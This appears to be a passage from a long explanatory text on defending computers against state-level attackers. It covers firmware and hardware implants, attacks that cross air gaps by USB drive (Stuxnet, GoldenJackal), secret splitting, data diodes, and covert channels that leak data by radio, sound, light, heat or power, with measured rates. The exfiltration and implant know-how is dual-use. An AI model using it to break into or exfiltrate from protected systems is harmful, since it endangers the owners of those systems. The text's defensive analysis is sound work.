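But four hours is plenty of time to copy a password or the day's messages. A restart also brings back the flaw that let Mallory in, because the DVD holds the same software until Alice makes a new disc. She also has to load her keys from somewhere. If she keeps them on a USB stick, she has a storage device again, although she can unplug it when she doesn't need it.

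A diskless machine depends completely on the image it starts from. If 500 servers in a data centre load their system from one central machine, and Mallory alters the image there, every server becomes infected at its next restart. The servers can refuse an image without a valid signature, but that check depends on the firmware on each motherboard.

### Implants below the operating system

In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, the first malware found in real use in the firmware that starts modern PCs. ESET attributed it to Sednit, a Russian hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. The attackers first took control of Windows and then rewrote the firmware chip on the motherboard, whose write protection was missing or badly configured. At every start, the altered firmware put a small malicious program back on the Windows disk, so reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk did not remove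 the infection. ESET told victims to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or, if they couldn't, to replace the motherboard.

LoJax would survive the removal of the disk but would have no Windows disk to write to. This offers little protection, because later attackers did not need to write to a disk. In 2022 Kaspersky described MoonBounce, another implant in motherboard firmware, which loaded its components straight into memory and left no trace of them on the disk.

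Some other implants are in the disk itself, so taking it out removes them. In 2015 Kaspersky reported that the Equation Group, which many researchers link to the NSA, could rewrite the firmware inside hard drives from about a dozen brands. Erasing such a drive and reinstalling the operating system didn't help, because the firmware could keep a hidden area that survived both. Kaspersky found this on very few machines and assumed that the group saved it for its most valuable targets. But most drives have no command for reading their firmware back, so nobody could scan many drives to learn how common the implant was.

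Servers have an additional weakness in their management controller, a small computer that lets administrators repair a server remotely, even when it is switched off, as long as it has power. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller software that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the controller over a network could skip its login and take full control of the server. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. CISA didn't say who had exploited it or against whom.

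Removing the server's disks would give no protection here, because the controller has its own storage. The controller can also present a file from the network to the server as an inserted disc, so an intruder could choose which operating system the server starts. Operators can put controllers on a separate network, or disconnect them and walk to the server when it needs repair.

An owner can also attach a reading device directly to the motherboard's firmware chip and compare the contents with the maker's official copy, without relying on the suspect machine to report them. Some motherboards have a physical switch or jumper that blocks writing to the chip, and malware can't move it. The network card, graphics card and keyboard would each need the same treatment, and makers rarely publish firmware for all of them.

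### Malicious circuits

Thompson warned in 1984 that bugs like his would become harder to detect at lower levels, and that in the processor's microcode they would be almost impossible to find. Researchers have since gone below microcode, to the transistors.

In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues worked out how to sabotage the random number generator of an Intel processor by changing the doping of some of its transistors. Doping adds traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts. The attacker adds no parts and moves no wires, so the chip looks normal under an optical microscope. The numbers still passed standard tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew about the change could guess a 128-bit key by trying about 2³² (4 billion) possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸.

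A team at the University of Michigan built a working example, called A2, in 2016. They added a tiny circuit to a processor that collected a little electric charge whenever a nearby wire switched. In normal use the charge leaked away, but if a program made the wire switch many times quickly, the charge built up and the circuit gave that program full control of the machine. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to include the right sequence. Wheeler notes that a single employee at a chip factory could plant such a circuit.

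Inspection has also improved. In 2014 another group showed that an electron microscope could reveal changes in doping. In 2023 researchers in Bochum photographed four types of chip layer by layer and compared the images with designs in which colleagues had planted 40 small discrepancies. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, which were still much larger than those in current processors.

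This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so Alice can examine only other chips, not the one she will use. An X-ray method demonstrated in 2019 may eventually allow inspection without destroying the chip. Inspectors also need the correct design to compare the chip with, and Wheeler points out that even chip designers and factories often have no legal right to see the details of circuits they license from others.

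Public evidence that anyone has hidden malicious parts in large numbers of computers is weak. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and no one has publicly produced one of the boards. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

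The evidence for tampering with selected shipments is much better. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden included photographs of NSA staff opening customers' shipments of Cisco equipment to install implants. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israel had sold Hezbollah devices with explosives hidden in them. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. The attack shows that a state can tamper with thousands of devices and get them past a suspicious buyer if it knows who the buyer is, although the pagers didn't contain computer implants.

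### Machines bought at random, and old machines

Alice can take advantage of this. If she orders a laptop online in her own name, Mallory can intercept the parcel. If she rolls dice to pick a shop, walks in and pays cash for a laptop on the shelf, Mallory has to have tampered with that laptop before anyone knew Alice would buy it.

Mallory could tamper with many more machines, but then she risks discovery. If she alters a fraction *f* of them and inspectors take apart *k* machines chosen at random, the chance that they get at least one altered machine is

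1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1% of machines are altered and 300 are inspected, the chance of finding at least one altered machine is 95%. If one in a million is altered, that chance falls to 0.03%, but Alice's chance of buying an altered machine is also one in a million. If Alice buys at random, Mallory must therefore either alter few machines and probably miss her, or alter many and leave evidence across the country. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered machine, which the work on doping makes doubtful.

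Choosing a laptop at random doesn't help against a weakness that every machine shares, such as the AMI flaw or a back door that the maker builds into the whole range. It also doesn't protect the laptop after Alice gets it home. She must keep it where nobody else can reach it, and the first time she connects it to the network, Mallory can attack it like any other.

Some people prefer a computer made before the compromise began, because a laptop that has been in a sealed box since 2010 can't contain an implant that Mallory devised in 2026. To choose such a machine, Alice has to know when the compromise began, and victims usually find out late. Salt Typhoon became public at least three years after it started, and Kaspersky traced the Equation Group's activity back to 2001 or earlier. A second-hand machine also has a history that the buyer can't check.

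Old machines have long-known flaws that won't be fixed, including weak firmware chip protection of the kind LoJax exploited. Connecting one to a hostile network would remove its only advantage. Old machines suit small, fixed jobs that don't need the network, such as encrypting text with a one-time pad, where the program is short enough to read in full. An organisation planning to rely on them should also buy spares early, because no more will be made.

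### Splitting a secret between machines

Alice may never find a machine she can be sure is clean, but she can arrange her work so that no single machine has to be. *Private and Reliable Communication with Untrusted Components* (Desmedt, 2019) surveys methods for doing this when a device's manufacturer has become an adversary or someone has hacked the device.

In one family of methods, people do the last step in their heads. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the code 4711. She rolls a ten-sided die four times and gets 8305. She subtracts this from the code digit by digit, adding ten wherever the result would be negative, and gets 6416. She sends 8305 from her phone to Bob's phone, and 6416 from her laptop to Bob's laptop. Bob reads both screens and adds the numbers digit by digit without carrying: 8 + 6 gives 4, 3 + 4 gives 7, 0 + 1 gives 1, and 5 + 6 gives 1.

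The phones and the laptops handle only random digits. Each half is a one-time pad for the other, so a spy who controls both phones learns nothing about the code, even with unlimited computing power, unless he also gets the other half. The two halves therefore must not travel unencrypted over the same hostile network. Desmedt cites experiments in which people found this kind of addition easy, but a message of 1,000 letters, at two digits a letter, takes 2,000 additions, or more than half an hour at one a second. The method would suit a password or a meeting place better than a long report.

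A hacked phone can still change a digit in its half, giving Bob a wrong code without his noticing, or lose its half, leaving him unable to recover the code. To detect or repair this, Bob would need more pieces on other machines, as he did when Alice sent one number over four paths.

Machines can also use a secret together without ever assembling it, a technique called threshold cryptography. In a toy version of the RSA signature scheme, the private key is 7, and to sign the number 2 a machine computes 2⁷ = 128 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, 3, since 29³ leaves remainder 2. The key can be split by giving one machine 3 and another 4, which add up to 7. The first computes 2³ = 8 and the second 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying these gives 128, and so the same signature, though neither machine has held the key. In a real system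 the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and the shares are random.

Each machine must check for itself what it is signing, just as people who jointly sign an update must. Threshold methods also protect keys better than documents. Two machines can jointly decrypt a letter, but Alice will want to read it on one screen, and the machine connected to that screen then has the whole text.

All this assumes that Mallory can't control both machines at once, so they should have as little in common as possible. Desmedt describes colouring machines by their weaknesses, so that machines on the same platform share a colour. Mallory's strength is then measured by how many colours she can take over, regardless of how many machines have each colour.

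Suppose Alice has three machines, two of them from the same maker. If any two machines can reconstruct her secret, that maker can read it. She should instead put one half of the secret on the third machine and a copy of the other half on each of the two that share a maker. Neither maker then has both halves, and Alice can lose one of the two machines that share a maker without losing the secret.

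It is hard to tell from the outside which machines share a colour. Eclypsium confirmed the AMI flaw in servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock, so a buyer who chose one of each for safety would have had three machines of the same colour with respect to that flaw.

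## How attackers get into machines that are not connected

Suppose Alice takes a laptop that has never been online, removes its wireless card and keeps it in a locked room. The laptop now has an air gap. Mallory can't send it a packet or log in to it. If she gets a program onto the laptop, she can't send the program new commands whenever she likes.

But documents, updates and spare parts still have to reach the laptop, and Alice has to take her finished work off it.

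### What still crosses an air gap

Most known attacks travel on removable media. Mallory infects the connected computer where Alice prepares her files and waits for her to plug in a USB drive. The infected computer adds a malicious file to the drive, and Alice carries the drive into the locked room.

A repair technician can do the same with a laptop that was on the internet the day before. Suppliers deliver spare parts, software installers and project files, and Mallory may find a small supplier easier to break into than its customer. Darktrace's *Why the Air Gap Is Not Enough* cites a 2018 US government alert about Russian hackers who targeted vendors and suppliers to reach energy companies. Darktrace sells security software, and the claim that the hackers "jumped the air gap" comes from later press reports. Someone who already has a key to the room may also help Mallory, for money or out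 of conviction.

On a connected machine, Mallory can try something, see it fail and try again a minute later. Across an air gap, she has to decide in advance what her program should look for and what it should do if the machine isn't what she expected. She may then wait weeks to learn whether it worked, or never find out. The work is expensive, and the security company ESET knows of no attack tools for air-gapped networks outside the well-resourced groups it classes as advanced persistent threats.

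### Stuxnet

Researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it.

According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Stuxnet was designed to reprogram the small industrial computers that run machinery and to hide the changes from the plant's operators. Its makers used several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's vendor. They also had to know the plant's equipment in detail before they started, because Stuxnet had to recognise its target and act without outside instructions.

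McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007. It spread only through the project files in which engineers store programs for Siemens controllers. If someone plugged a drive into an infected computer, Stuxnet infected the project files on the drive. It therefore crossed the air gap in the engineers' own work files, which the plant could not do without. This version closed valves in the enrichment system. Later versions spread more aggressively and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

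How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz failed within a fairly short time, which was more than expected even for a model that often broke. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* concludes only that the failures "could have resulted" from Stuxnet. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president at the time, admitted to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges.

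Nobody has established how Stuxnet reached its target. Hogan, a Symantec researcher quoted in iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, guessed that someone had persuaded an engineer or operator to plug in an infected drive. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* named a Dutch engineer, recruited by Dutch intelligence, who it said had brought Stuxnet in, possibly inside a water pump. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, objected that a water pump can't carry it.

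### Seventeen attack frameworks

ESET (2021) compared every publicly known framework for attacking air-gapped networks and counted 17 over 15 years. A framework here is a set of malicious programs that work together to get data across the gap. All 17 spied on their targets, attacked Windows and used USB drives, and at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker sending data out by radio, sound or heat, although researchers have shown that this is possible.

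A hostile file on a drive does nothing until the isolated machine runs it. Some frameworks exploited a flaw in Windows that ran the file as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. Others tricked the user with a decoy document or a tampered installer, and a few relied on an accomplice who started the program on purpose. More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a newly inserted drive. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts in the ten years before the review. Alice can close this route by switching the feature off and installing the fixes, though the fixes also have to be carried across the air gap.

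In most of the frameworks, an infected computer with an internet connection prepared the drives and sent the attackers the data that came back on them, so the attackers could be anywhere. The rarer "offline" frameworks had no such computer, and ESET infers that someone on site handled the drives.

About half the frameworks could only send data out. Their operators couldn't update the software on the isolated machine or send it new commands, so it kept doing the tasks they had built into it. Most of the others accepted only a few commands, such as one to steal files whose names matched a pattern.

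### Drives that replace the network

GoldenJackal is a spying group that targets governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how the group, starting in 2019, reached isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus.

1. Someone plugged an infected drive into the isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder. It was a program, which installed itself, surveyed the computer and saved the results on the drive.
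2. Someone plugged the drive back into a computer with an internet connection. Malware there sent the survey to the attackers' server, which replied with programs to run on the isolated computer.
3. The drive went back to the isolated computer, which ran the new programs. This time nobody had to click anything, because the first program was already running.

The embassy's staff thus carried messages between the attackers and their malware, and the attackers could look at the survey before deciding what to send. GoldenJackal used a different set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. There, some infected computers collected files, others passed on commands and others sent data out. ESET considers it unusual for a group to deploy two such toolsets in five years. ESET could not work out how the group first got in, and neither ESET nor Kaspersky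 could say which country it works for, according to Security Boulevard's *GoldenJackal Targets Embassies, Steals Data from Air-Gapped Systems* (2024).

Other groups have since built similar tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One of the campaign's tools hides the files on a drive and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place, so anyone who tries to open a file starts the malware. Another uses the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out, and can address a command to one particular computer. Park names no air-gapped victim, so this is evidence of what the group can build, not of a successful break-in.

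The evidence for a 2025 case is thinner. IBM researchers Mühr and Chung, in *Mustang PandaことHive0154、更新されたToneshellバックドアと斬新なSnakeDisk USBワームを投下*, describe a China-aligned group's worm, which spreads on USB drives and runs only on devices with an internet address in Thailand. They suggest the group may be targeting isolated government computers. But an isolated computer has no internet address for the worm to check, so the worm would presumably have to run on connected machines and use the drives to deliver something else.

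### Attacks that nobody found

All these cases are attacks that someone discovered. Security companies find most new malware because their products report suspicious files over the internet, and a product on an air-gapped machine can't send those reports. ESET notes that several of the 17 frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a copy of them in use.

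The record of known attacks is probably distorted, because an attack that relays data through a connected computer leaves traces that security software can detect, while an accomplice who carries a drive in and out of the building leaves very few. Offline frameworks may be rare or just hard to find. The same is true of attacks on systems other than Windows and attacks that don't use USB drives.

The record also leaves out failed attacks. If Mallory's program reaches the wrong machine, or its one-way report never reaches her, nobody outside her team is likely to hear of it. Without the number of attempts, nobody can work out how often air gaps stop attacks.

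This objection doesn't undermine ESET's advice that defenders deal with the methods attackers are known to use before spending money to counter exotic ones. A USB drive is cheap for attackers, whatever other methods they may have.

### Checking that the gap exists

Some networks that look isolated are still connected. In June 2026 the security company Sygnia published an investigation of an intrusion into a major organisation by Velvet Ant, a Chinese-linked group. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Backdoored Linux* (2026) reports that the group was in a part of the network with no direct internet access, but other servers were connected to both that part and the internet-facing side. The hackers used an internet-facing web server as a bridge to open live sessions deep inside the network. Because the isolation was logical, they did not need anyone to carry in a drive.

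The earliest traces date from 2016. The hackers had replaced the programs that check passwords on Linux machines, and some of the replacements recorded every password people typed. Resetting the passwords first would only have given the hackers the new ones, so defenders had to compare the login programs with clean copies and remove the altered ones before changing the passwords.

This kind of mistake seems to be common. According to the Czech magazine Computertrends, a CISA report on election systems found that the "air gap" was often only an assumption, and that testers took full control of networks within hours or days.

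### An air gap as a schedule

An inspector who traces every cable and finds no connection has shown only that the machine is disconnected at that moment. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) argues that an air gap is better understood as a schedule of connections. The paper calls the set of links that are always live A and the set that open only at certain times R. For an air-gapped machine, A is empty, so an inspector who looks for live links correctly finds none. The machine's exposure is R, the set of channels through which anything ever crosses.

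Suppose Alice plugs a USB drive into her laptop for ten minutes each week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so an inspector who comes at a random time has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing attached. But the drive crosses the air gap 52 times a year. If a technician also connected a repair laptop in March and Alice replaced the keyboard in June, R has three members, and an inspector in August would see none of them.

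Alice can't block all three permanently without making the laptop useless. She can check each item as it crosses, which takes 54 checks a year and no effort in between. Checking files after she has opened them takes as much effort as checking them before, but is too late. Takashita points out that she has an advantage over the defenders of an ordinary network because she decides when anything crosses.

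He also concludes that fewer crossings make the defence cheaper. Whether they make the laptop safer depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each trip has an independent 1% chance of bringing in malware, and that a check stops nine out of ten infected drives. The chance of at least one infection in a year is then:

| Trips | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 41% | 5% |
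| Every month | 11% | 1% |

If the danger comes from the files, however, switching from weekly to monthly trips hardly changes the yearly risk, because each drive then carries four weeks' worth of files. Monthly trips would still slow Mallory down, because a relay like GoldenJackal's could exchange messages with the laptop at most 12 times a year instead of 52.

Takashita's argument is weak because he assumes that checking what crosses an air gap is enough to keep malware out. He reads Stuxnet as a case in which the defenders had confirmed that there was no connection and weren't watching when the drive went in. There is no public account of how Natanz checked its drives. It may have checked every one, and a scanner that looks for known malware could have passed a file that used unknown flaws. Takashita says he adds no new measurements of air gaps, but Alice can still use his argument to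 improve the inspection. The inspector should ask for a list of everything that has crossed the gap in the past year and who checked it.

### One-way links

A data diode replaces some of those trips with a permanent one-way link. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software can send a reply over the link.

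If the diode points outward, a power station can send its temperatures and pressures to head office all day, and an intruder at head office can't send a command back. This protects the controls from tampering by anyone on the outside network. It doesn't protect secrets, because malware that arrived on a drive could send out whatever it found through the diode.

If the diode points inward, an intelligence agency can take in news reports and satellite images, and nothing can leave by that link, so the agency's secrets are safer. About half of the attack frameworks ESET studied were built only to send data out, and this link would be useless to them unless someone also carried drives out of the building. But a hostile file can still come in through the diode and delete or falsify the agency's records.

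An organisation that installs one diode in each direction has rebuilt a two-way connection. Putting a strict filter on each diode makes this safer than an ordinary cable, but Mallory can still try to send commands through one and collect the answers from the other.

Diodes are also awkward to use. The sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived, so it has to send everything several times. If one packet in 1,000 gets lost and the losses are independent, sending three copies reduces the loss rate to one packet in a billion. Most software also requires replies, so each side needs an extra computer that imitates the other side.

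Nuclear plants are the best-known users of data diodes and air gaps. According to Computertrends, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to use one or the other to separate reactor safety systems from outside communication. The commission's rule itself requires strong protection in general terms, and its guidance describes the one-way design as an acceptable way to provide it.

### Cleaning what comes in

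Scanners look mainly for malware that someone has seen before. File sanitising instead keeps only what the reader needs. A separate computer opens the incoming document, extracts the text and pictures, and writes them into a new file in a simple format. This leaves out hidden scripts and malformed data, including any that a scanner would have missed.

The computer that does this has to open the hostile file, and a flaw in its software could let the file take it over, as NSO's files took over iPhones through an image library. It should therefore hold no secrets and start from a clean copy of its system each time. Sanitising can't help with updates, because an update consists of code and there is nothing harmless to extract. Alice has to rely on signatures and independent rebuilding instead. Sanitising also doesn't detect false information. If Mallory changes the safe pressure for a pump from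 9 bar to 90, the sanitiser will copy the wrong value.

Many organisations run these checks on every incoming drive at a transfer station, a dedicated computer. Staff plug their own drives only into this station, which copies the approved files onto a drive that the organisation owns. The isolated machines accept only the organisation's drives. A register of who carried each drive across and when helps investigators, which is important because the isolated machines send no reports.

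But if the organisation's drive returns to an internet-connected station, it can carry a survey of the isolated machine back to Mallory, as the drives in the embassy did. Write-once discs avoid this. Alice burns the files onto a disc, reads it on the isolated laptop and shreds it, so nothing comes back. A disc also lacks the small processor inside a USB stick, which an attacker can reprogram to act as a keyboard and type commands. Alice still needs a way to take her own work out, and that route needs separate checks.

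### Taking infrastructure off the internet

In late July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 small water systems in Minnesota. Computertrends reports that the control units were online through mobile modems and still had their default passwords. CISA then advised operators to take such equipment off the internet as soon as possible.

Some people want to go much further. Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, argues that most things, from electricity substations to refrigerators, never needed to be online. His figure for the gain in security from an air gap, about 1,000 times, is a guess. The cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, in a speech reported by Computertrends, proposes taking only the most critical systems offline, namely the controls of power grids, waterworks and sewage plants, national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, and the command of weapons. He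 would connect these sites to each other by private lines, let data out through diodes, and keep AI from operating anything inside. He wants to act now because he believes the real defence was the scarcity of experts, who used to need weeks to find one badly configured machine, and that AI has removed that scarcity.

Vaughan concedes that isolation won't stop an intelligence service with an agent inside, and gives Stuxnet as the example. He claims that isolation prevents software from carrying out an attack by chance, so that an attack once again needs a person, a plan and physical presence. He is right about the person and the plan, but the claim about physical presence is too strong. Attackers ran most of the frameworks ESET studied entirely by remote control, and the person physically present was an employee who didn't know what was on the drive.

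The private lines Vaughan proposes would run through a telephone company's equipment if a utility rented them, and an intruder like Salt Typhoon may already be in that equipment. Vaughan answers objections about cost by noting that power companies own so much unused fibre along their routes that they lease it to others, but a small waterworks has no such fibre. If every site shares one private network, malware brought into one site on a drive could also spread to the others.

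In 2021, attackers hit the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did not hit the pipeline's controls, but fuel deliveries stopped anyway. Vaughan concludes that the boundary should enclose only systems that could cause physical harm. That boundary would have prevented an intruder from wrecking the pipeline, but customers would still have been without fuel. To keep a service running, its operator also has to know which connected systems it can do without, and for how long.

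An air gap also makes a system harder to run day to day. Outside experts can't log in to help after an attack, as Darktrace notes, and updates arrive late. Suppose a town has ten pumping stations and each takes 40 minutes to visit. Checking them all in person once a day takes nearly seven hours, about one employee's full working day. If an outward-only link sends the readings to the office, the employee needs to drive out only when something needs changing.

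## How data can leave a machine with no network

Suppose Mallory's program reached Alice's isolated laptop on a drive, and Alice has since stopped taking drives out of the room. The program has found the data Mallory wants but has no connection to send it over. It can still influence the radio waves, sound, light and heat that the laptop gives off. If Mallory can detect any of these from outside the room, the program can signal to her.

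### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the person who called it. Suppose Alice runs a tax program that Mallory wrote, on a computer they share. The operating system stops the program from sending Mallory messages or writing files she can read. But the program can compute hard for one second to signal a 1 and pause for one second to signal a 0. Mallory can read these signals by running a small job and noticing when it slows down.

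*A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes another leak, for which the program needs only permission to read a file. If the system blocks writes to a file while someone else is reading it, Mallory can keep trying to write to it. Each time the system refuses, she learns that the program has the file open.

Covert channels are paths that nobody meant to carry information. Lampson thought designers would have to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

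The program is fully confined only if Mallory's measurements have the same probabilities whatever the program does. If X is the program's behaviour and Y is what Mallory measures, then for every x and y

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y).

The program can signal to Mallory if her measurement depends even slightly on its behaviour. Ruling this out requires the measurement to be statistically independent of the behaviour, just as Shannon's perfect secrecy requires the ciphertext to be independent of the message. Noise slows the signalling but doesn't prevent it, because the program can repeat each bit. Suppose Mallory guesses each bit correctly 60% of the time, when pure guessing would give 50%. If the program sends each bit 101 times and she takes the majority of her guesses, she gets about 98% of the bits right.

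Alice's program and Mallory's job on a shared computer use the same processor. An isolated laptop and a spy outside the room may share air, light, temperature and electrical wiring. Even a cable that inspectors monitor can carry a second message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that a fibre meant to carry data as changes in brightness can also carry data in the light's polarization.

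### Reading a screen from outside

Some machines leak secrets without any hostile software. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped whenever an encryption machine took a step. His colleagues, working in a building across the street, then recorded the machine's signals and recovered about three-quarters of the messages.

In 1985 Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a screen from the radio waves it gave off. Screens of that period drew the picture line by line, and the voltage inside changed with the brightness of each point. The changing voltage produced the radio waves, so a receiver synchronized with the lines could redraw the picture. The NSA and NATO set limits on how much their equipment may emit, under the name TEMPEST, which people now also use for the eavesdropping itself.

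Van Eck's method uses a side channel. The eavesdropper gets only what the machine happens to leak, so a key that never appears on the screen stays secret. A covert channel requires hostile software on the machine, but that software can pick out the key and shape the signal so that it is easy to receive. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson showed how a program could do this by displaying patterns that made the screen transmit radio signals. The program Tempest for Eliza later used the same effect to play music on a nearby AM radio.

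### Turning parts into transmitters

Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published most of the known methods. A program on the machine usually sends data by switching some part of the computer between two states, one for 1 and one for 0.

- **Radio.** Any wire whose voltage changes quickly is a weak antenna. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, had a program alternate between writing to memory and pausing, and picked up the emissions from the wires between the memory and the processor.
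- **Magnetism.** A busy processor draws more current, which changes the magnetic field around it. The compass sensor in a phone can detect this.
- **Sound.** Most adults can't hear tones above about 18 kHz, but many speakers can play them and many microphones can record them. Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, used a smartwatch as the receiver. Removing the speakers doesn't make a computer silent, because its fans, disks and power supply also make noise. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) uses sound from the screen.
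- **Light.** A program can flicker a disk or keyboard light, or change the screen's brightness too slightly for people to notice. Mallory needs a camera or light sensor with a view of it.
- **Heat.** A hard-working processor warms the air, and the temperature sensors in a neighbouring computer can register the change.
- **Power.** The computer's changing demand for current also shows up in the building's wiring, where Mallory can attach a sensor.

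One recent method addresses the difficulty of getting a receiver near the target. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) displayed patterns that made a video cable emit signals imitating LoRa, a long-range radio standard for devices such as environmental sensors. Ordinary LoRa receivers accepted the signals as genuine. The screen can stay black while the cable transmits, so a passer-by would see nothing odd. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker could use a receiver someone else had already installed nearby and collect the data over the internet.

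*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) shows how a computer can leak data by switching USB devices on and off. A spy can read the bits from whether a mouse's light is on, or whether a phone plugged into the computer shows its charging symbol.

### What the laboratories measured

The table combines results from these four studies with earlier ones compiled by Sun and colleagues, by Choi and colleagues, and in *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025). All the methods except BitJabber, EMLoRa, TEMPEST-LoRa and SPECTER come from Guri's group. A software-defined radio is a general-purpose receiver that a program tunes and decodes.

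| Transmitter | Bits per second | Distance | Receiver and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GSMem, 2015) | 100–1,000 | 1–5.5 m | Phone with altered firmware |
| Memory (BitJabber, 2020) | 100,000–300,000 | Under 3 m | Software-defined radio |
| Memory (EMLoRa, 2021) | 1.25–14 | 40–137 m | Software-defined radio |
| Memory (RAMBO, 2024) | 1,000 | 3 m | Software-defined radio; 2–4% of bits wrong |
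| Memory (RAMBO, 2024) | 100 | 7 m | The same radio; no bits wrong |
| Video cable (AirHopper, 2014) | 100–480 | 7–22 m | Phone with an FM radio |
| Video cable (TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025) | 21,600 | 53 m | Ordinary LoRa receiver, outdoors |
| Video cable (TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025) | 180 | 132 m | Software-defined radio, outdoors |
| Processor, magnetic (MAGNETO, 2021) | Up to 5 | Nearby | Phone's compass sensor |
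| Speakers, ultrasound (MOSQUITO, 2018) | 10–166 | Up to 8 m | Another computer's speakers, used as microphones |
| Laptop speaker, ultrasound (SmartAttack, 2025) | 5 | 9 m | Smartwatch; no bits wrong |
| Mouse light (SPECTER, 2026) | 1 | Line of sight | A person or camera |
| Processor, heat (BitWhisper, 2015) | 1–8 per *hour* | Up to 0.4 m | Neighbouring computer |
| Power supply current (PowerHammer, 2019) | 10 or 1,000 | Along the wiring | Current sensor on the power line |

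The researchers controlled both ends of the connection in these tests, and some of the results are fragile. In SmartAttack, every error rate for the laptop is close to a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. A connection that gets one bit in 20 wrong would still deliver 24 bits without an error about 29% of the time. At 50 bits per second, the laptop's error rate was 12.5% at 6 metres, zero at 7, 100% at 8 and zero at 9. Guri lists the same nine error rates, apart from rounding, for a separate set of speakers, so one of the two columns may be a copying mistake.

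Sun and colleagues define the maximum distance as the farthest point where at least some messages arrived intact. Each message in the distance tests carried only 24 bits, so a 256-bit key would take 11 messages.

Choi and colleagues tried five kinds of USB device on two computers. None worked on the Linux desktop, and the keyboard and headset adapter failed on the Windows laptop. The researchers also received signals by radio, but only with the antenna touching the USB cable, and they report no overall error rate. To hold an antenna against Alice's cable, an attacker would have to be in the room with it.

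### Bandwidth and noise

Shannon, who proved the limits of perfect secrecy, also found the limit on how fast anyone can send data through noise:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, the highest rate at which the receiver can recover the data with arbitrarily few errors. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies the signal uses. S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power.

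A channel with a bandwidth of 1,000 Hz and a signal as strong as the noise can carry at most 1,000 bits per second. If the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 14 bits per second, which is still enough to steal a password. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the power of a radio signal to a quarter. When the signal is already much weaker than the noise, this also cuts the limit to about a quarter.

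In the RAMBO tests, the signal was about 6,300 times as strong as the noise at half a metre, but only about 6 times as strong at 7 metres. Guri also tried sending 5,000 bits per second or more, but in most cases more than 5% of the bits were received incorrectly because each bit was too short to stand out from the noise.

A program can reach a more distant receiver by sending more slowly. The receiver then adds up the signal for each bit over a longer time, and random noise partly cancels out. Sun and colleagues received 21,600 bits per second at up to 53 metres outdoors, and 1,160 bits per second at 87.5 metres. They reached 132 metres at 180 bits per second, but also used a more flexible receiver and a better antenna.

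### How long a secret takes to leave

The time needed to send data out is the number of bits divided by the transmission rate. A page of 3,000 characters has 24,000 bits, and a terabyte has 8 trillion.

| Rate | 256-bit key | One page of text | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 125 days | 114 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 250,000 years |
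| 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 24 seconds | 250 years |
| 21,600 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 12 years |
| 300,000 bits per second | 0.001 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 10 months |

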